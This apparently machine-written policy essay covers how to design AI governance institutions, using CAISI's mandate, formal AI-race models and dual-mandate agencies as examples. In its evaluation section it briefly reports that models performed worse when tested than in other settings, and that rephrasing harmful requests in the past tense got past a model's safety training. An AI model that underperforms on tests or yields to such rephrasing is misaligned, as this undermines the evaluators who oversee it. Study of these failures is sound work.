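# Designing AI governance institutions that can handle new risks and support national strategic advantage

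## What an AI governance institution does, and what it is asked to achieve

An AI governance institution is a public body through which a government tries to understand, steer or control artificial intelligence. Britain's AI Security Institute mainly runs tests. The European Union's AI Office supervises companies under a law. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing centre in the Department of Commerce that has since been renamed. None of the three existed before 2023, and governments still disagree about what such a body should do and how much power it needs.

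AI governance institutions are hard to design partly because governments want them both to find and contain dangers from AI, including ones nobody has identified yet, and to help the country use AI to become richer, better armed and more influential than its rivals.

### The two goals

National strategic advantage is a country's lasting ability to gain more economic, military and diplomatic power from AI than its rivals do. For example, a country has this advantage if its small businesses, schools and armed forces adopt AI early and keep using it well, while public anger over lost jobs holds its rivals back.

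People disagree about how lasting a national advantage in AI can be. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), of the American research organisation RAND, describe a common expectation that the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks) will gain an overwhelming and enduring lead. They think an all-out race based on that assumption would endanger the United States. A commentary in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, treats advantage as something a country has to win repeatedly.

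*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), also from RAND, uses a list from earlier writers of five races that make up the AI competition: to build AGI, to adopt AI across the economy, to dominate the world market for AI, to turn AI into military and intelligence power, and to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. Jackson argues that safety matters in this competition because a country keeps only its net benefit, the gain from AI minus the cost of accidents, misuse and disruption. Suppose one country gains $100 billion from AI and loses $40 billion to accidents and fraud, while another gains $80 billion and loses $10 billion. The second country comes out ahead, with $70 billion against $60 billion.

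An emerging risk is a danger from AI that is new, or that changes too fast for existing rules and data to describe it well. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. In one of its cases, several developers tested new models in 2025 and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, so they added safeguards before release. They had to decide without knowing how large the danger was. The report calls this the evidence dilemma, in which a government may lock in a useless rule if it acts early or leave people exposed if it waits for proof.

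Resilience is the ability to absorb a harmful event, keep working and recover. In a resilient society, for example, a power company can return to manual control after an AI system fails. An institution is resilient if its staff can keep doing their job through shocks and changes of government, such as a testing centre that continues to publish results after its director leaves. CAISI is currently a poor example. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that, in November 2026, CAISI had no permanent director and was no longer publishing its research.

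### How a frontier model reaches the public

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones in use at the time. To build one, developers first collect and clean a huge quantity of text, images and other data. They then pre-train the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, which gives it a broad base of patterns to draw on. In post-training, they reward wanted outputs and penalise unwanted ones, testing as they go. They then combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, a filter for harmful content or a tool for browsing the web, and release the result. After release, they continue to monitor and update it.

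A company's staff may use an AI model before the company releases it. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. A company can correct or withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that others have already copied. A government that first examines an open-weight model on release day is therefore too late to stop the weights from spreading.

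### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. It may be a fixed set of scored questions, or an exercise in which testers act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model. For national security tests, developers often give CAISI a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI. Testers can then see what the model could do for someone who had bypassed those safeguards.

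Testing a model takes longer than it may seem. The think tank IFP, which estimated the cost of CAISI's duties, points out that a model's performance depends heavily on the software around it, so testers have to try many set-ups to find the best it can do. They also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to check whether it solved a problem properly or found the answer by brute force, and whether the problem itself was sound.

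Even careful tests miss problems, so a clean result does not prove that a model has none. Bengio and colleagues report that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how models behave after release, and that in some experiments models performed worse when tested than in other settings. In another study, researchers got past a model's safety training by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense.

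### Why governments know less than developers

AI developers know what data went into a model, what went wrong during training and how the model did in their own tests, but they keep much of this to themselves, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as trade secrets and security. They also have in-house models that are stronger than anything on sale. Outsiders cannot check the work by repeating it, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020.

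Governments add to the problem. IFP argues that public knowledge about frontier AI tends to circulate among specialists rather than government departments, and that briefings for policymakers are rare and bland because there are too few experts to give them. The consequences became clear in 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sharply increased AI's ability to carry out large cyberattacks on its own. Experts had been warning for more than a year that such a model was coming. Yet according to IFP, the White House hastily set up a task force in the days after release, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the agency responsible for defending the country's critical infrastructure against hackers still had no access to Mythos.

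Developers themselves cannot always predict what a new model will do or explain why it gave a particular output. Better access would give officials what the company knows, but it would not answer questions that the company cannot answer either. In a few areas the government knows more, since it has classified intelligence about hostile states and its own specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. That is one reason for a developer to cooperate with a public testing body even when no law requires it.

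### The functions an institution may have

Governments can give such a body six kinds of work.

| Function | What the work consists of | Goal it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what AI systems can do | Evaluating models, following progress abroad, briefing officials | Both |
| Setting standards | Writing guidelines, test methods and technical norms | Both |
| Checking developers | Examining whether a company meets the law or its own published promises | Containing risk |
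| Stopping dangerous activity | Delaying a release, ordering a repair, taking a product off the market | Containing risk |
| Responding to incidents | Gathering reports, warning others, finding the cause, restoring services | Containing risk, with some gain in advantage |
| Helping industry and government use AI | Giving advice, acting as a contact point, opening markets | National advantage |

Car safety is a useful comparison because a single American regulator has much of what the table lists, and its powers don't depend on carmakers volunteering. The Associated Press describes how the road safety agency crash-tests cars with dummies inside, publishes the results and sets national standards. The agency can also order a recall.

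Measuring what AI can do serves both goals because officials can use the same results for each. A measurement of an American model's hacking skill helps the people who defend hospitals and power stations. Comparing it with the same measurement for a Chinese model also shows how far ahead American firms are, which matters to anyone deciding which chips to let China buy. Standards can also serve both goals. A good security standard prevents harm, and if other countries adopt a standard that suits one nation's products, that nation's firms will find it easier to sell abroad.

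Some of the other entries are open to argument. Incident response is safety work, but it may also serve strategic advantage, since on Jackson's reasoning a country that recovers quickly keeps more of what it gains from AI. Jackson also suggests that a reputation for responsible deployment could help a country's firms win markets, and if so, checking developers would serve advantage too. Both arguments rest on hypothetical scenarios rather than measurements. Checking and stopping seem to impose the most visible costs on the firms concerned, and any strategic return on them seems to come later and be harder to see.

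### One body with both goals

CAISI shows what happens when a government gives a single small organisation both assignments. President Biden created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, with a mission, as MeriTalk summarises it, to lead American efforts on AI safety and trust. On June 3, 2025, the Trump administration renamed it and set out six tasks in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*:

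1. Write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards.
2. Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests for capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological dangers and chemical weapons.
3. Assess what American and adversary systems can do, how widely people are adopting foreign AI, and how the international competition stands.
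4. Look for security holes and hostile foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden ways in for an outsider).
5. Work with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies on tests and test methods.
6. Represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and help to secure American dominance of international AI standards.

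The second task is mainly about containing risk, the sixth is about advantage, and the third and fourth serve both. CAISI's staff might find a danger in an American model under one task and then, under another, have to argue against a foreign rule aimed at the same danger. In an opinion piece the day after the announcement, Carvao (2025) called Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory because the secretary promised both to hold AI to national security standards and to stop those standards from limiting innovators.

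The list deliberately gives CAISI no power to inspect a company against its will or to hold back a release. A week earlier, Lutnick had spoken of offering a place where someone could check whether a model was safe, and had added, in remarks that ETCentric reproduces, "we're not going to regulate it." The list also omits incident response. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 partly addressed this by proposing a network through which banks, utilities and others would report AI-enabled attacks and warn one another, but IFP notes that the plan's recommendations do not legally bind the agencies.

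The phrase "demonstrable risks" could also be a problem, because an emerging risk is, almost by definition, one that nobody can yet demonstrate to a sceptic's satisfaction. The words "such as" allow CAISI to look beyond the named risks, but an official who wanted to prevent this could cite the same sentence.

When the change was made in June 2025, FedScoop judged that the body's main role was more or less the same. A month later, Carvao saw a shift from long-term risk reduction and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. Both readings hold up reasonably well, because the testing continued but the official reasons for it changed. By the time it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It has also assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai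 released in June 2026. The task list also stayed almost the same after the body's next change of name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeats it nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### The decisions a designer has to make

Anyone designing an AI governance institution, or judging another government's design, faces ten decisions. Their order matters because the early decisions narrow the later ones. For example, there is little point in giving an office the power to stop model releases if its staff cannot tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

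1. Work out where safety and national advantage really conflict, and where a measure serves both.
2. Decide whether one agency should have a dual mandate, a legal duty both to promote the industry and to regulate it.
3. Choose where in government the body sits, and what will keep it working after the ministers who founded it have gone.
4. Give it enough staff, money and access to models to form its own view of what AI can do.
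5. Settle who checks the developers: public inspectors, private firms with government approval, or the developers themselves.
6. Decide whether anyone may delay or stop a release, on what evidence and for how long.
7. Arrange for the rules to change as the technology does, and for someone to test whether they work.
8. Prepare for the incidents that will happen anyway.
9. Choose how to use chips, government purchasing and the protection of AI companies' secrets to support the national position.
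10. Decide what to share with allies, what to keep from rivals, and what to agree with both.

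## Working out where safety and national advantage conflict

A government will want a weak regulator, or none, if it thinks safety work will lose it the lead over its rivals, and will fund a strong one if it thinks safety work protects that lead. So the first decision depends largely on the facts about when making AI safer slows a country down and when it helps. Formal models of AI races mostly show a conflict between safety and advantage, at least for a developer or a state acting alone. The argument that safety helps depends on what happens after the race, when a country has to live with the technology it has built.

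### A race in which precautions cost the lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the conflict in a very simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety effort *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

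A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9, team B has 0.6, and both know it. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety effort. If both take complete precautions, A wins with a score of −0.1 to B's −0.4, and there is no disaster. But B can take the lead by cutting its safety effort below 0.7, A can respond by cutting its own, and so on. At an enmity of 1, B has nothing to lose by cutting, so A can stop only when B has no precautions left to drop. B's score is then 0.6, which A can match with a safety effort of 0.3. A still wins, as it would have if both teams had been careful, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 70%.

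If the enmity is halved, the safety cuts stop earlier, when A's safety effort is 0.6. To overtake A, B would have to cut its own effort to 0.3, which would give it a 30% chance of a success worth 1. Letting A win gives B a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options have an expected value of 0.3, so B has no reason to cut further, and the chance of disaster is 40%. In general, the leader's safety effort equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

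In the full model, chance sets each team's capability somewhere between 0 and a ceiling, µ. A high ceiling means that skill counts for a lot compared with the one point a team can gain by dropping every precaution. When no team knows even its own capability, a team that trims its safety effort by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it. Against that, it adds ε to the risk in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, *n* being the number of teams. Gain and loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*). Similar formulas cover teams that know their own capability, or everyone's. They give these chances of disaster:

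| Set-up | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less hostility between teams always lowers the risk, while adding teams usually raises it. The one exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Extra teams then make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race.

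Oddly, the safest case in every row is the one in which teams don't know how close their rivals are, because a team that knows a rival is close behind knows it has to cut corners. This would be awkward for a body like CAISI, which measures how far apart the leading developers are and has published some of its findings.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady pace. The risk of disaster begins when the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. Both firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high, the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain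 because a firm that can hide its progress for a few months can build a large lead before its rival reacts.

The teams in the 2013 model choose their safety effort once and cannot react later. Real developers release AI systems every few months and watch one another closely, so the newer model looks more realistic on this point. Officials therefore shouldn't treat the older model as a reason to keep test results secret.

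The 2013 model's results depend on its assumption that safety subtracts from capability (*c* − *s*). If a precaution also improves the product, for example by making an AI system follow instructions more reliably, a developer can take it without losing any lead, and the race to the bottom doesn't start. How often precautions improve the product is an empirical question that can't be answered from the model.

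### How large the conflict might be

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) quantifies the gap between racing and restraint. The model covers the period from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them, but only one lab can win the commercial prize.

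| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four labs racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule for all labs, at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule for all labs, no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan takes from a worked example by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The model adds the comparison with the other rows and an explanation of it. A lab will accept another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger. Acting together, the three labs would accept a month that cut the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, just enough to make up for getting their money later. A racing lab requires a cut of 8.3 points. It counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates,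 which adds 0.5 points to the requirement, and its fear of losing the prize adds another 7.5.

Safety rules that don't limit speed can therefore make labs race faster. If a regulator made every lab raise its safety work from 5% to 25% of computing power, the labs would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving less for customers. The chance of catastrophe would still fall, from 75% to about 54%, but the faster race would offset part of the gain. Delay also helps only if safety research makes progress in the meantime. If it makes none, a slower race only prolongs the exposure to danger, and Gan finds that even a common rule would not slow the labs down.

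The model leaves out foreign rivals. A common rule for American labs does not bind Chinese labs, so internationally it resembles one competitor restraining itself, which in the model achieves far less than a rule for everyone.

The number of competitors matters in other models too. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that splitting the same resources among more firms leads them to put less into safety and more into speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, all of them keep racing even though the expected payoff from reaching AGI is negative. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources makes the race safer below that number of firms and more dangerous above it.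 A government that gives its AI industry money or computing power could therefore make the race either safer or more dangerous.

Two papers disagree about whether the prospect of a large enough catastrophe would make rivals cautious. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it would not, because the loss is the same for every player and so cancels out when a player compares waiting with deploying. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can either race towards superintelligence, at a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. They find that if the loss is large enough compared with the prize, each state does best to pause, even out of pure self-interest. With a smaller loss, both states may prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the laggard races. When the two are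 nearly level, they tend to race.

These two papers differ over whether one player's restraint changes the odds of disaster. If a rival will deploy an equally dangerous system next month anyway, restraint barely changes those odds, and the loss from a disaster does cancel out. If the leader is well ahead, its own system is the main danger, so its caution reduces the risk. The larger a country's lead, then, the more it gains from being careful.

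There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a game in pairs. In each round, a player could advance one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely, and each unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback at the end. The researchers predicted in a preregistered plan that players would choose the unsafe option less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. Players were, however, more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Falling behind seemed to have the same effect, though this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. These last two findings are exploratory, and a game for small stakes is very different from a boardroom decision.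 Still, they fit the models, in which people respond more to their rival than to the danger.

### The argument for being first

The Trump administration believes that the United States is in an AI race and must win it. Jay Clayton, the national intelligence chief whom Trump put in charge of a new AI task force in October 2026, told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." According to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), Clayton added that coming second would increase "identified and unidentified risks", particularly from adversaries, and that being first would help the country deal with them.

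This makes speed a safety measure and treats dangers that nobody has yet listed as a reason to hurry. In the terms of the 2013 model, Clayton is describing an enmity close to 1. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the same attitude as a formula in which a state's security is its own capability minus its rival's, weighted by the intensity of the rivalry. A state that pauses while its rival carries on becomes less secure at once, whereas the danger from a badly controlled AI lies in the future, so both states cut safety work to the minimum. Clayton's position is therefore rational for a single country, but if both countries adopt it, they end up in the riskiest rows of the table. It also assumes that the winner's own system is safe enough to use and that the lead lasts long enough to be worth having.

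The argument also has a commercial version. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* (June 2026), Dean Ball, a former White House official, argued that developers earn back a significant fraction of a frontier model's cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and profits shrink. Each week of delay shortens that period. Ball gives no figure for the fraction, and he had an obvious interest in the question because he was about to join OpenAI, but the mechanism is plausible. It also makes time the scarce resource, so a $1 million safety test that runs alongside training may matter less to a developer than a free one that delays release by three weeks.

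In the same essay, Ball calls the security concerns legitimate and wants outside auditors to check the labs, so he isn't arguing that governments should leave developers alone. He objects to an American system of release approvals in which nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a developer had to do to pass.

### The case that safety keeps a country ahead

Jackson starts from sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, which argues that some systems will have serious accidents however good their safety devices are. Their many parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and everything happens too fast for people to step in. Perrow imagines two failures that combine to start a fire and silence the alarm. Adding another alarm then makes new combinations of failures possible. Jackson expects AI agents, which act quickly and sometimes unpredictably, to make power grids, payment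 systems and hospitals more like these systems.

If accidents are inevitable, the countries that suffer least from them gain an edge. Jackson's five races come partly from *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, in which Kahl and Mitre also say that reaching the frontier first is not enough. Jackson adds a distinction between a sprint to advanced AI and a marathon of using it. The winner of the sprint receives both benefits and costs over many years. Preparing for accidents can help in all five races, for example by making it less risky to adopt AI widely.

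How much protection helps a country depends on how severe the accidents are. Jackson describes four possible worlds. In the first, accidents are small and local, and the benefits far outweigh them. In the second, larger accidents cancel most of the benefits. In the third, the costs slightly exceed the benefits, and in the fourth, the costs overwhelm the benefits, so a country without protection might not survive. For the second and third worlds, Jackson graphs a runner-up that gets advanced AI later than the winner but has 5% lower costs. In both, the runner-up eventually comes out ahead.

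The graphs don't include yearly amounts, but invented ones show that the result depends on how large the costs of AI are relative to its benefits. Suppose AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year, and the winner of the sprint has costs of 95 a year, so it keeps 5. A rival with costs 5% lower pays 90.25 and keeps 9.75. If the rival starts three years late, its total overtakes the winner's about 6.2 years after the winner began. If the winner's costs are 20 instead, the winner keeps 80 a year and the rival keeps 81, and the rival's total doesn't catch up until 243 years after the winner began.

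| Winner's yearly costs (benefits are 100) | Winner keeps each year | Rival keeps each year | Years until the rival overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 9.75 | 6.2 |
| 80 | 20 | 24 | 18 |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 63 |
| 20 | 80 | 81 | 243 |

So the argument that a careful runner-up will win works only if AI costs nearly as much as it brings in. In the mild case in the last row, even a rival with no accidents at all would need 15 years to catch up. Jackson describes the costs of AI incidents so far as relatively modest, with most of the harm falling on those who caused them, so the world of 2026 is closer to the bottom row than the top. Much worse accidents are possible. In 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and cost about $13 billion, though AI wasn't involved. But it would take many such events every year for the losses to approach the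 value that governments expect from AI.

These calculations also assume that costs stay constant, that an early winner doesn't use its lead to hold others back, and that each country bears the harm from its own accidents. If the winner's accidents spill across borders, its rival enters the long-term competition with losses and no benefits to offset them.

Even so, costs that are 5% lower benefit both the winner and the runner-up in every row of the table. Many of the measures Jackson has in mind concern how companies and public services use AI, so they don't slow anyone's research and would have no minus sign in the 2013 model. Jackson finds that neither the American AI Action Plan nor China's five-year plan treats this kind of preparation as a source of national advantage, though both include some of it.

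### Does speed last, and does regulation cost it?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) disputes the "Regulation Sacrifice", its term for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri argues that giving up oversight would not bring the promised benefits of a lasting lead, faster innovation or greater security.

The main evidence on whether a lead would last is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, according to a 2025 Stanford report. If a rival catches up within months, a country that gives up its safeguards for speed loses them permanently in return for a brief lead. Arbel and Tokson (2026) likewise say in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the race with China isn't worth running.

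A short lead can still be worth a lot to a company. In Gan's model, a three-month head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by about 1.25, and Ball's argument requires a lead of only a few months. But a firm's profit in one season is different from a lasting national advantage, and Abiri's figures are mainly evidence against the claim that speed produces a lasting national advantage. They also weaken part of Abiri's own case, because if dangerous capabilities spread within months whatever anyone does, rules for domestic firms can't keep those capabilities out of the world for long. At best, the rules give defenders some time to prepare.

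The political scientist Jeffrey Ding's work suggests that being first matters less than many officials suppose. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review of Ding's book on technology and the great powers, explains two theories of how countries rise. One is that they dominate a few leading industries. Ding argues instead that they have risen by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through many industries. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he therefore says that the United States is training for a sprint when it should prepare for a marathon.

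The argument works only if AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity. An article by Ding in China Leadership Monitor cites a study of job advertisements in which machine learning looked more like a general-purpose technology than 3D printing or blockchain did, but this evidence is only suggestive. In testimony to the Senate intelligence committee, Ding (2023) said that the argument concerned economic growth and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. The history of electricity is therefore no reason for military leaders to worry less about a sudden jump in cyberattack capability.

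It isn't clear whether the United States or China is ahead in AI adoption. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* reports a Microsoft estimate that 26.3% of working-age Americans and 15.4% of working-age Chinese were using AI in November 2025. But China had more users, about 150 million compared with 58 million in the United States.

Ding's theory weakens the case for skipping tests to gain a few weeks, because a few weeks matter little in a process that takes decades. It also strengthens the case against safety measures that keep strong models in the hands of a few approved organisations, which is why Ball cites Ding too. By this account, a rule's effect on national strength depends on whether it makes hospitals and small firms confident enough to use AI or shuts them out.

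The second promise, that deregulation speeds up innovation, should be the easiest to test. The standard reference is the Porter hypothesis, named after the economist Michael Porter, which holds that well-designed environmental rules can push firms to innovate in ways that partly or fully repay the cost of compliance. Abiri cites Porter's 1995 work with Claas van der Linde and a review of later studies that Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato published in 2017. They conclude that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can lead firms to invent cleaner technology.

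That small effect is good evidence against the claim that regulation cripples an industry. It is much weaker support for Abiri's stronger claim that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD", because it doesn't show that regulation helped, and two successful firms are too few to establish a trend. AI developers are also quite different from carmakers. A factory that fits a filter can sell the same product for years, while a frontier model may be out of date before its developer has completed the compliance work.

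The available estimates of what it costs to comply with AI rules are poor. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats two estimates for the European Union's AI Act, that compliance could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost and that it could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. Both are upper limits that researchers calculated in advance rather than measured in firms that had complied, and the first dates from 2021, before the Act was law.

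The 17% and €400,000 figures also can't both describe a frontier model. On a model that costs €200 million, 17% would be €34 million, whereas €400,000 would be 0.2%. On a small company's €2 million product, the same €400,000 would be 20%. If the fixed sum is roughly right, the burden falls mainly on small firms and barely affects the developers whose models worry governments most. That is a reason to favour rules that apply only above a certain size or level of capability.

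*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) points out that firms facing high regulatory costs, and fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue, have good reason to obey the letter of the law while avoiding as many of its requirements as they can. If they do, the country bears the cost of regulation without the intended safety benefit.

Some writers expect the benefits of trust to outweigh the cost of safety measures. Nguyen argues in *Assuring Intelligence* that American airlines opposed safety reporting at first but later found that a better safety record gave them an advantage over competitors. Nguyen also cites OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent that managed people's email and calendars. Within days of its spread in January 2026, researchers found serious security holes and more than 230 malicious add-ons, and some companies banned it. Nguyen concludes that adoption of unchecked AI will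 be limited because buyers in health care, finance and government won't accept it. This forecast is reasoned and backed by cases that Nguyen selected. Data showing that buyers pay more for independently checked models would greatly strengthen it.

### Sorting the measures

A designer can ask whether safety conflicts with national advantage for one measure at a time, though the general question is too broad to answer. The designer has to separate a country's net benefit from its advantage over rivals, because a measure can increase the first and reduce the second. Suppose one country gains 80 a year from AI and its rival gains 75. The first country publishes a safety technique that cuts its own accident losses by 2 a year. The rival has more accidents, so when it copies the technique, its losses fall by 4. Both countries are safer and richer, but the first country's lead has shrunk from 5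 to 3. Whether publishing was worthwhile for the first country depends on how much the rival's accidents would have harmed it.

For each measure, policymakers should ask whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and then whether it widens or narrows the gap with rivals. The evidence above suggests that the effect on the gap depends on whether the measure takes up time just before release or runs alongside development, whether it also binds rivals, and whether it makes people at home more or less willing and able to use AI.

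| Measure | Effect on danger | Effect on the lead over rivals |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps both goals** | | |
| Rehearsed plans for running essential services when AI fails | Lowers the cost of accidents | Raises net benefit without slowing research |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Keeps dangerous models from criminals and hostile states | Makes rivals do their own work |
| Government tests that run during development | Finds problems before release | Costs little time, and shows officials how far ahead the country is |
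| **Trades one for the other** | | |
| A speed limit that binds only domestic developers | Lowers risk at home if safety research uses the time | Lets foreign rivals catch up |
| Giving strong models only to a few approved users | Limits misuse for a while | Slows the spread of AI through the economy |
| Dropping pre-release tests | Raises risk | Gains weeks, which matter most in a close race |
| **Helps neither** | | |
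| A release review with no published standard | Doesn't tell developers what to fix | Adds delay that nobody can plan for |
| Paperwork that firms can satisfy on paper alone | Changes little in practice | Costs money, above all for small firms |

The first measures to remove are those that help neither safety nor national advantage, since removing them does not reduce safety. A government can often remove them without giving up the underlying power. For example, it can keep a release review but publish the standard the review applies.

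Entries can also move between the groups. A speed limit moves from the second group towards the first if rival countries accept it too. Restricting a model to approved users may be well justified for the few months software companies need to repair the security holes it can exploit, but only a burden after that. A country with a two-year lead can also take precautions that it would find very hard to maintain if its lead were only two weeks.

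## Deciding whether one body should both promote and regulate AI

Somebody in government has to judge whether three more weeks of tests are worth delaying a new model. If one agency both promotes and regulates AI, the same officials weigh both sides. If separate agencies do these jobs, each argues its own side and a minister, a court or the legislature settles the dispute. A government can also keep both jobs in one agency but give promoters and regulators different managers, budgets and staff.

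| | One body with a dual mandate | Two separate bodies | One body with internal walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Information** | Promoters and regulators share what they learn from companies | Each has to ask the other, or ask companies twice | Flows only if rules and computer systems allow it |
| **Expertise** | One pool of specialists | Two employers compete for the same few people | Both sides can use the same technical staff |
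| **Incentives** | Staff favour the goal on which results are easier to show | Each side pursues its own goal and may ignore the other | Each side has its own goal, but a shared boss may prefer one |
| **Blame** | One head answers for accidents and for lost growth | The regulator takes the blame for accidents and gets no credit for growth | Each side answers for its own work, and the head for both |

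The main argument for combining the jobs is that doing one provides information useful for the other. Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail*, recounts how Congress considered taking bank supervision away from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, after the 2008 financial crisis. Fed chairman Ben Bernanke and others replied that close contact with banks gave the Fed data it needed to set monetary policy. Critics thought the Fed might be lenient with weak banks to hide its own policy mistakes. Congress left supervision with the Fed, but added a vice chairman to take charge of it and moved consumer protection into a new bureau devoted solely to that purpose.

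The case against combining the two roles rests on incentives. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, explains why a combined agency may neglect one of its goals even if everyone in it is honest and hard-working. When two goals conflict and only one is easy to measure, the agency will put its effort into that one, because Congress and the president can see and reward success there. This happens even without regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees.

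Biber's main example is the US Forest Service, which for decades put timber ahead of wildlife and recreation. Timber is easier to count than rare animals. In 1960 Congress passed a law that listed the other uses alongside timber, but the service didn't substantially change its priorities until the late 1980s and 1990s.

An AI agency would face the same problem. It can count the companies that adopt AI each quarter, but not the attacks prevented because a test led a developer to add a safeguard. On Biber's theory, the agency would gradually give priority to promotion. But testing models helps with both goals, as the overlap in CAISI's task list suggests, so the theory gives no reason to split testing between two bodies.

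### Three American agencies that lost a dual mandate

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both developed nuclear power and licensed reactors. By the early 1970s, critics had argued for years that its safety programmes were too weak to prevent a meltdown or limit the harm from one. In 1974, Congress split the AEC, giving safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and development to a research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

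The split didn't change attitudes immediately, since much of the NRC's staff came from the AEC. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC.

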